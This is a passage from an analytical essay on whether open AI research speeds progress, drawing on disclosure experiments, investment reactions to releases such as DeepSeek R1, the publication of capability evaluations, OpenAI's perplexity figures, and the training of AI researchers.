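Openness can also reduce effort, because people have less reason to work hard on something a competitor can copy. Natural experiments seldom separate this loss from the gain from reuse. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani separated the two in a field experiment, published in 2015 as *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They divided 733 participants in a programming contest into matched groups and gave every group the same problem in computational biology. Some groups could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while others worked in secret until the end.

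Fewer people took part in the open groups, and those who did worked less. Their solutions were still better on average, because they concentrated on the approaches that were scoring best. The gain in average quality from reuse was larger than the loss from reduced effort. The secret groups tried a wider range of approaches and got more uneven results. The frontier of AI depends more on the best result than on the average one, and trying a wider range of approaches makes both outstanding successes and failures more likely.

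Sharing made research less varied in the contest but more varied among mouse researchers. I think these results are consistent, because an engineered mouse is a tool for studying many different questions, whereas a leading contest entry is an answer to a question that everybody is working on. In machine learning, sharing a general tool like PyTorch probably widens the range of research, while sharing a detailed recipe that tops a popular benchmark encourages people to do the same thing.

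### Fresh starts and refinements

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tried to explain mathematically why sharing solutions should speed up progress. They collected nine datasets, with 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. One contains the scores of 10,439 algorithms on 385 AI tasks. Others cover superconducting materials, protein structures, data-science competitions and Formula 1 lap speeds. In each dataset, they counted records, meaning attempts that beat all earlier ones.

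If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt would have a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. Adding up these chances gives about ln n records after n attempts. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would produce only two or three more records. At the other extreme, if every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many records. All nine datasets fall between these extremes.

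Yin and Wang's model has two kinds of attempt. In a fresh start, an innovator draws a random score for every part of a solution. In a refinement, the innovator takes the current best solution and redraws the score of one part. When that part improves, the innovator moves on to the next.

Refinement alone shows where the growth rate comes from. Suppose a part has a random score and innovators redraw it w times. The original score is still the highest with probability 1/(w + 1), because each of the w + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Some parts therefore improve at once, while a few resist for a very long time. Adding these probabilities over n attempts gives an average wait of about ln n attempts for each improvement, so the number of records grows as

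n / ln n.

With this formula, increasing the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the number of records by about 7.5. Fresh starts add only a term proportional to ln n, which soon becomes negligible. In the model, as in the data, the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be.

Disclosure matters in the model because people can refine only solutions they can see. The number of records from refinement is roughly proportional to the share of attempts that refine the current best solution. If publishing that solution doubles the share, it roughly doubles the number of these records for any given number of attempts, without changing the shape of the curve. Records in a closed system therefore also grow at the n/ln n rate, as long as someone inside keeps refining the best solution.

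Yin and Wang tested the effect of disclosure in 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries. The problems were NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer, so contestants looked for good approximations. In the earlier contests, everybody could see the leading entries throughout. The organisers of later contests hid the entries for the first two days and then opened them. Yin and Wang compared the hidden phase with the same period of the fully open contests and with the open phase of the same contest. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same interval.

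This supports the model, but several things could have inflated the number. The organisers did not assign the rules at random, so the early and late contests may have differed in other ways. Comparing phases within a contest avoids that problem but creates another, because contestants can combine two days' worth of other people's ideas at once when the entries become visible. Yin and Wang give no margin of error for the 2.3 figure. Most importantly, they counted records regardless of size. A contestant who can see the leading program can take the lead with a small change, so 2.3 times as many records could mean far less than 2.3 times as much improvement.

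Yin and Wang also found that in closed data-science competitions, where solutions stay hidden, the current record holder kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. They attribute the difference to access, since only the record holder can refine the best solution. But record holders are probably also better at the task, which would produce some of the same pattern.

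The AI data can't show conclusively how openness affects AI. They cover an average of only 27 algorithms per task, and they come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, so they include no closed period to compare with an open one.

### Do these results carry over to machine learning?

Yin and Wang predict that developers who share models and methods will together set records faster, and that outsiders will find it increasingly hard to overtake a developer who keeps its best work private. The other studies also found that access increases follow-on work, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to machine learning. The size of the effect is less certain. Williams warns that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. If they did, a 25 percent fall in research on the restricted genes would mean a much smaller fall in genetics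 as a whole. The studies of mice and patents have the same limitation, and only the wartime study measured scientists' total output in leading journals.

Research cycles are shorter in machine learning than in genetics. A laboratory can often test a new method on small models within days, so a year of secrecy would hold up more rounds of follow-on work than it did in genetics. But rivals can also rediscover a hidden method sooner, as they did when they matched o1 in about four months, which shortens the delay. These two effects may roughly cancel out for a single result. If everyone stopped publishing, however, rediscovery would slow down too, so shorter cycles probably increase the effect of publishing as a general practice.

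Contest results like the figure of 2.3 are, however, likely to overstate what sharing does at the frontier, because testing ideas there takes more computation. Entrants in a programming contest can try out a new idea on an ordinary computer, while a frontier developer may have to book thousands of chips. If the developer already has more promising ideas than it can test at full scale, another published idea will often displace one of its own and add little. Papers that save computation, such as the one on the Chinchilla scaling law, or that report dead ends, as DeepSeek's did for tree search, are exceptions because they leave a developer with more chips for other work.

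Code and model weights are also easier to copy than mice, which somebody has to breed and ship, so releasing them should have a larger and faster effect than opening a mouse colony. But machine-learning work is harder to keep fully closed, because users can examine a product or train another model on its outputs. Contestants in the hidden phases had no product to examine. The studies may therefore understate the effect of releasing a model and overstate the effect of withholding a paper.

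Weak patent protection makes it easier for others to build on published AI research, but it can also discourage companies from funding that research. Celera and DuPont disclosed their work but restricted how others used it, whereas AI developers seldom enforce patents on methods. Google obtained a patent on the Transformer, and its main rivals build on the architecture anyway. Because others can in practice use a published method freely, publishing it speeds up progress more than publishing a patented invention does. The companies in Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu's study could still sue imitators after the patent office published their applications early, so disclosure did little to reduce the reward for inventing. An AI company that publishes its best method may have no such protection, and if it expects rivals to copy the method, it has less reason to pay for the research. Murray and colleagues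 found that scientists created as many new engineered mice after the restrictions ended as before, but this is limited evidence that AI companies would keep investing, because academics are rewarded for their papers, while a company that trains frontier models has to recover its costs from customers.

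## Does publication raise demand and investment?

Fear of being copied can make a company spend less on research, but publishing a result can persuade others to spend more. If a result shows that something works, or probably will with more computing power, rivals and investors may fund similar projects. That money pays for chips and staff, so capabilities improve sooner.

Publication may not lead to more chips. Readers may already have expected the result, any new investment may come out of another AI project, and if chip factories are already at full capacity, extra money may only raise prices. When the money does buy more chips, the gain can be large. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, doubling developers' computation equals about three months of progress.

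### Demonstrations

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right label 15 percent of the time and the runner-up 26 percent. The three researchers then founded a company with no product, which Google bought in March 2013. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Google paid $44 million after bidding against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. The bidders mainly wanted to hire the researchers.

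Governments reacted more to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul in March 2016. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced a five-year AI programme of about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million). Officials could hardly have designed it in two days, so the match probably hastened or enlarged a plan they already had. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. That plan must also have taken more than two months to write.

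In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a 2019 email made public in an American antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he had dismissed game-playing systems as stunts. He changed his mind when the laboratories that built them used their computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. Although Google had published the design of its model BERT in 2018, Microsoft needed about six months to train the large version itself. Scott also called Gmail's autocomplete "scarily good" and wrote that he had become "very, very worried".

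Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, forwarded the email to the finance chief on 12 June 2019 to explain "why I want us to do this". Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the next month, and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* links the email to the investment. Because Google had published BERT, Microsoft could find out how far behind it was. However, the released email is heavily redacted, and Nadella's reply suggests that he already wanted the deal.

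Demonstrations of GPT-3 seem to have attracted more attention than the paper. Cottier found that excitement rose sharply only after people with access to OpenAI's interface began posting examples on Twitter. He estimates that the model came 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push." Cottier couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge.

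### Forecasts that make spending look safer

Publishing a scaling law can make investors more confident that a planned model will succeed, and so persuade them to pay for it. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and would earn $300 million if the model turned out well. An investor who thinks it has a one in four chance of success expects to get $75 million back and declines. If a scaling law raises that estimate to one in two, the expected return is $150 million and the investment looks worthwhile.

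Cottier concluded in a study for Rethink Priorities that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories lacked this confidence in the gains from scale. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. At that ratio, a trial for a $100 million run would cost at most $10,000.

Forecasts soon appeared in fundraising. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors it would need a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws and would have known them without publication, but their investors might not have.

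A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not the revenue that investors need. It also shows that each further improvement in loss costs more than the last, which could put some investors off.

### Products and revenue

The rush of spending that followed ChatGPT's release is better explained by the product itself than by published research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a short web post. In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. In May, Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, about 50% more than analysts had expected. OpenAI had published the main method behind ChatGPT, training on human feedback, in March 2022, but no comparable rush of spending followed that paper.

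The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about more funding, so even ChatGPT's launch doesn't explain all of the investment.

Revenue now gives developers a reason to spend. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It also had $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. In an earlier draft, Anthropic put its planned spending on data centres and chips at $518 billion and attributed it to expected growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic also said in the draft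 that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

Anthropic would have these reasons to buy chips even if it had never published a paper, because its customers pay for what the models do. Publication may still have a small effect on this spending. The payments due by 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, over twice the company's 2026 rate of revenue, so committing to them depends on a forecast of growth. Published evidence that models keep improving makes that forecast easier to believe.

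### The reaction to DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors first concluded that the industry would need fewer chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that between the market close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, a loss of about $590 billion in value, and a world index of semiconductor companies fell 12 percent. Meta, which buys chips, gained 1.9 percent.

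The timing suggests that investors reacted more to attention than to new research. In December, DeepSeek had put the cost of training the base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. It released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved a week later, after outside analyses had circulated and while the app was climbing to the top of Apple's chart.

Demand for chips then rose. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Usage of closed models from the four leading American laboratories rose almost fortyfold, although their share fell from 64 to 23 percent. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource because each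 use has become cheaper. It is unclear how much of this growth R1 caused, since other developers were also releasing reasoning models and agents, which use many tokens per task.

People can also mistake coincidences for responses. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) says that OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January in response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, the day after R1's release, but must have planned it well before.

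President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but people disagreed about what the government should do. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats R1 as evidence that American controls on chip exports had failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the week of the crash that R1 made the controls more important.

Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 affected share prices differently. Moonshot charged much more for K3 than DeepSeek had for R1. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 percent both times, but in July Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent, while two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35 and 17 percent. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about the cost of AI and K3 as news about competition. Moonshot was soon reported to be seeking a stock-market listing at a value of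 about $30 billion. It also had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. A release can therefore make it harder for some developers to raise money while helping the publisher attract investors and giving it a reason to buy chips.

### How could anyone measure the effect?

Economists often use event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected anyway:

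abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly it usually moves with the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 2 for Nvidia. The market's 1.5 percent fall would then explain 3 points of Nvidia's 17 percent fall and leave 14 for DeepSeek and any other news. But Nvidia made up roughly a fifteenth of the S&P 500, so its own fall accounts for about 1.1 of the index's 1.5 points. Using the index as a baseline therefore subtracts part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

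The choice of dates also matters, because a study of R1 that covered only 20 January would miss the crash on 27 January. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes both dates in its calendar of major releases and finds that shares more exposed to AI outperform less exposed ones around such releases. Averaging over many events reduces the influence of unrelated news, as long as developers don't time their releases to suit the market.

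Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, applied a similar method to American government bonds and 47 model releases. Long-term interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open-weight one, though in some tests the rise was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Rates may have risen because open-weight models lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would be direct evidence for the demand pathway. Björkegren also considers it possible that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI differently, or that the dates coincided with unrelated news.

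Stock prices are also a poor measure of investment in AI. An analyst judging by the fall in chip stocks after DeepSeek released R1 would have predicted lower spending on chips, but spending rose.

Stated reasons are more direct evidence, especially in private documents written before a decision, such as Scott's email. A prospectus is useful because investors can sue a company for misleading them, though the document is also written to sell shares. Interviews after a success are less reliable because people may credit whichever paper later became famous.

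The timing of rival projects can rule out some explanations, as it does for o3-mini. To show that a publication caused a project, researchers would need to know when the rival approved the budget and what it had planned to spend before the publication. Companies seldom disclose either. Even with those records, researchers may not be able to separate the paper's effect from that of a product or leak the rival saw within the same few months.

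### Publishing what models can do

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have to decide whether to publish the results, since alarming results also advertise the models. Paul Christiano, who had helped start ARC Evals, a testing team that later became METR, argued for publishing in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He meant mainly tests and results for agents (systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps), including minor design details that are hard to separate from the results.

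Christiano accepted that this information could attract investment and help researchers build better agents. But he thought developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and safeguards, and governments will act too late. He guessed that better understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration.

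His main reason for thinking the cost small is that early investment uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also thought a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. If c is the fraction of a day regained and v the value of a later day relative to one now, the net gain from one day's acceleration is

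c × v − 1.

When v is 2, there is a loss of one day if c is 0, no gain if c is 0.5, and a gain of 0.8 days if c is 0.9.

This argument is weaker if the investment goes into producing more chips. Christiano notes that c must average zero across all forms of progress, and he puts it well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. Buying existing chips early may slow growth later, but long-term contracts can encourage suppliers to build more factories. The contracts in Anthropic's prospectus make this a bigger concern than it was in 2023.

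Christiano also argued that publishing results mostly informs outsiders, because people who build language models already know what the models can do. That is a good argument for informing governments, but publication also informs investors, who are outsiders too. He replied that many people were already pushing AI forward as fast as they could, so shortages of chips and trained staff would limit the effect of extra enthusiasm, while policy depends more on a shared, clear view of the facts.

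Critics also objected that developers might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. ARC Evals reduced this risk in 2023 by publishing how many of the agents completed each task, which made models harder to compare. Another objection was that early investment might teach developers how to build agents well, and so get more out of each stronger model. Critics also argued that Christiano's trade of time now for time later is a bad one if the next generation of models is already dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

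### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of progress that competitors could use as well as regulators. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is another name for loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

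where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

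Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. He acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify disclosing them. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

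The essay could help a rival decide what to fund, though it doesn't explain how to train a better model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the scores hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. Pachocki attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. A developer that had doubts about larger pre-training runs now has evidence that they are worthwhile. Christiano's argument about outsiders isn't very reassuring here, because rival developers are best able to use these numbers.

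Microsoft soon reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let Microsoft use the test data, and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Such comparisons would help developers check that they were all keeping to a limit, but they also show each company how far behind it is. Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may have kept it from doing so until 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public.

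Perplexity alone would be a weak basis for a limit. Pachocki notes that scores are hard to compare across different test data, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could keep perplexity above the limit while improving its models through post-training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he proposed no initial limit or date. Rivals can use the figures in their spending plans immediately, while much of the safety benefit depends on an agreement that developers haven't made.

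## Does training researchers speed up AI progress?

Money from investors and customers speeds up AI research only if developers can find people who know how to use it. Open research helps train those people. A student who learns from public papers and then joins a developer adds to the pool of researchers. An experienced researcher who moves between developers doesn't enlarge the pool, but may bring knowledge the new employer lacked.

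### From student to employee

A student can learn much of machine learning for free. In 2015, Stanford published online the notes and assignments for its course on neural networks for images, and Andrej Karpathy, who helped design the course, has since made videos in which he writes a small GPT from scratch. The student can also use public code and a released model to reproduce a published result, change something and write a paper, which serves as a credential. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that developers who release their tools benefit too, because new employees already know how to use them.

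Most people with new AI doctorates from North American universities take jobs in industry. Their share rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022, according to a survey of universities reported in Stanford's annual AI Index, while the share who stayed in universities fell from 42 to 20 percent. These figures overstate the supply to frontier developers because industry includes many companies that don't build frontier models.

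Companies also hire the professors who train AI researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. They found that students at the universities these professors left later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. Hiring a professor gives a developer a researcher immediately, but it may leave the industry with fewer well-taught graduates a few years later.

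AI companies are now also drawing academics from outside computer science. Celia Ford's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a professor in such fields. These people are unlikely to make models more capable, but universities lose experts who might have criticised the companies from outside.

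### The compute divide

Access to more computing power is another reason for researchers to leave universities. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most computation for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with authors from industry reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. The gap has probably widened since then. According to the AI Index's 2025 edition, companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024, but that figure includes models of every size, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

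Academics responded by working on models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied Google's BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Such releases keep the skills that students learn at university closer to what developers need. A student who has adapted a current language model can be useful to a developer within weeks, sooner than one who has only trained small networks.

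Even with released models, students rarely get to run a training job on thousands of chips or see what goes wrong in one. They learn that at a company. Public research can therefore bring many people up to the level of a new employee, but senior employees' skills remain scarce and mostly inside a few organisations.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

DeepSeek is a useful test of how far people can get using public knowledge, because most of its staff never worked at an American university or company. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, to look up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution, which published the study, released an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

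| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can develop world-class researchers without relying on Western expertise. This fits where DeepSeek's researchers studied and worked, but they also read Western research. Barnett traced 12 of the 17 methods he listed for DeepSeek-V3 to other organisations, several of them American or European. A more natural reading is that published papers and code let Chinese universities teach methods from abroad to people who stayed in China. Nobody has tested this by estimating what DeepSeek's researchers would have known without those papers.

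The authors with American experience may still have contributed more than their numbers suggest. In the first study, they averaged 2,168 citations, about twice the average for all authors. But 31 of the 49 had an American affiliation for only one year, and many of the 49 later returned to China. Talented people are also more likely to get a place abroad, so their citations don't show that American training made them better.

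The data are rough. Almost a quarter of the people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper labelled data or handled business and legal compliance. OpenAlex can also mix up people who share a name, and it probably did so here, because the affiliations it gave for DeepSeek authors in 2025 included Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. The rise in median citations partly reflects how often other researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers.

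### What departing staff take with them

Some employers think their staff know enough that it is worth paying them not to join rivals. London-based Google DeepMind has contracts that stop some employees from joining a competitor for months after they leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), citing Business Insider. Some senior researchers have to wait a year on full "garden leave", when the company pays them not to work. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively because the work was sensitive.

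Besides protecting secrets, non-competes keep a skilled worker from a rival for a while and discourage people from resigning, since few employers want to hire somebody who can't start for a year. But the time limit makes more sense for protecting secrets than for denying rivals skill, because a good researcher will still be good after a year away, when much of what they knew about unpublished methods will be out of date. Rivals, for example, needed only about four months to match OpenAI's o1. The limit may also exist because British courts enforce these clauses only if they are reasonable.

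California doesn't enforce non-competes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and most of Google's American AI staff are based there. Researchers in the state can move to a rival the week after they resign, though they still may not hand over trade secrets. Evidence from other industries suggests that enforcing non-competes reduces such moves. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there then changed employers less often, with the largest drop among those in narrow technical fields.

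Publishing a method does less to spread it when researchers change jobs often, because they would take it to new employers within months anyway, at least to companies that can afford to hire them. If contracts keep researchers from moving, a paper may be the only way for rivals to learn the method without rediscovering it. Garden leave also slows research directly by keeping skilled people from working.

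### Safety training programmes

Programmes that train people for AI safety research teach skills that are also useful for making models more capable. The largest, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks and has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. In 2023, MATS acknowledged the criticism that such programmes encourage talented people who end up advancing capabilities.

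In MATS's own 2024 survey of graduates from its first four cohorts, few reported working on capabilities. Of the 72 people who responded, 46 percent of those surveyed, 49 percent worked or interned in safety research, a category that generally includes safety teams at frontier developers, and 29 percent did safety research independently. One person, 1.4 percent, worked on capabilities. Two more people in capabilities work answered later, which would bring the total to three of 74. According to MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's pre-training team, another worked on both alignment and pre-training at Anthropic, and the third was in an incubator for safety start-ups.

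People who had moved into capabilities work might have been less willing to answer a safety programme's survey, so their true share could be higher. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post by an employee of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote that MATS's career data showed eight graduates in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, which would put 11 percent of the two groups combined in capabilities. MATS says that about 80 percent of its graduates now work directly in AI safety or security.

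None of these figures shows the share who join frontier developers. An analysis of a 2025 MATS survey puts that share at 50 to 100 percent for each cohort, but it also puts 83 to 100 percent of the same people at AI safety organisations. Its written summary gives lower numbers than its table. Either the categories overlap heavily or the table contains mistakes.

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's own programme since early 2025. Each gets about $15,000 a month for computation, which partly makes up for what universities lack. Anthropic reports that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. The programme no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems, and work in either area can make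 models more capable or cheaper to run.

Defenders of the training programmes say people who want to work on capabilities don't need their help. In 2023 MATS argued that so many people already saw AI as the next big thing that its programme was very unlikely to be adding to the excitement. But it worried that access to mentors at frontier developers would attract applicants with no particular interest in safety, and said it would keep selecting for people interested in safety.

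This reply is in tension with what the programmes claim elsewhere. Among the MATS graduates who described their job applications in 2024, 49 percent said the programme had improved their skills and 38 percent said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, and 60 percent named a programme or organisation it funded among the four main influences on their careers. If training makes that much difference to a safety career, it probably makes some difference to the careers of graduates who switch to capabilities.

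A better defence is that one more person matters more in the smaller field. A second commenter on the Coefficient Giving post gave a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this even split very pessimistic. But the ratio is the wrong measure for someone mainly concerned with how quickly AI advances, because the capabilities group still grows by 5 percent.

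MATS guessed in 2023 that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers worked on things, such as image generation, that had little to do with dangerous AI. That reason doesn't apply to a graduate on Anthropic's pre-training team. If eight graduates take safety jobs for every one who takes a capabilities job, the programme does more harm than good only if each capabilities job does more than eight times as much harm as a safety job does good. That seems unlikely for a typical job, but a few people can have far more effect than the typical researcher.

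Critics of the wider movement support this point with the history of the leading developers. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people working on the risks of AI, and that, counting them, those efforts have probably been strongly harmful so far. The post's author replied that the same efforts must then also be credited with the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world would face those risks more blindly. She also expected much less acceleration from now on, because so many people and so much money are already in AI for other reasons. This last argument is fairly strong for a programme that trains a few hundred people a year.

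### How much does one more researcher add?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress if the chips stay the same. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, shows how this works:

R = A × L^0.4 × C^0.6

Here R is the speed at which methods improve, L is the number of researchers, C is the computation they have for experiments, and A is a constant. The exponents are illustrative, and nobody has measured them well. Because they add up to one, doubling both people and computation doubles R.

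| Change, starting from 1,000 researchers | Change in the speed of progress in methods |
|---|---|
| One more researcher | +0.04% |
| 5% more researchers | +2% |
| Twice as many researchers | +32% |
| Twice as much computation | +52% |
| Twice as much of both | +100% |

A gain of 0.04 percent over a year equals about three and a half hours of progress in methods. In the earlier example, where effective compute grows 15-fold a year and methods account for about two-fifths of that growth, capabilities would arrive about an hour and a half sooner. The 5 percent increase in the commenter's example would add about a week of progress in methods each year. These gains would be smaller if some of the new researchers would have joined anyway.

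The formula also assumes that people can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computation and all the chips are already in use, another person to run experiments doesn't speed up progress.

Some researchers add much more than the average one. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers hires someone from a rival, whose knowledge of what failed there saves 1 percent of the computation the developer uses for experiments. This is like having 1 percent more computation, and raises R by 0.6 percent, 15 times as much as one average researcher does. When chips are scarce, such knowledge helps more than an additional researcher, which would explain why DeepMind puts its longest restrictions on a few senior people even though thousands of new graduates enter the field every year. For the same reason,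 a paper reporting failed experiments may speed up a developer more than a course that trains several new employees.

### When AI systems do some of the research

AI agents can now do part of the work that developers used to hire junior researchers for. In January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, reported that safety organisations had mostly wanted people who could develop an existing idea through one experiment after another, but that this was starting to change, partly because coding agents had made the engineering easier.

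In the formula, agents add to L. If they do as much work as 9,000 researchers, L rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If they can also do everything a person can, one more person then raises R by only 0.004 percent, or about 21 extra minutes of progress in methods a year.

The answer is very different if agents need people to choose their tasks and check their results. Suppose each person can direct agents that do the work of nine researchers. A new employee then adds ten researchers' worth of work, which again raises R by 0.04 percent. Since the tenfold increase in L has made R about 2.5 times as fast, the same percentage increase now adds 2.5 times as much progress as before. So the value of another researcher depends on whether a developer is short of people to direct agents or of chips to run them. Running agents makes a shortage of chips more likely, because the chips they use are unavailable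 for experiments.

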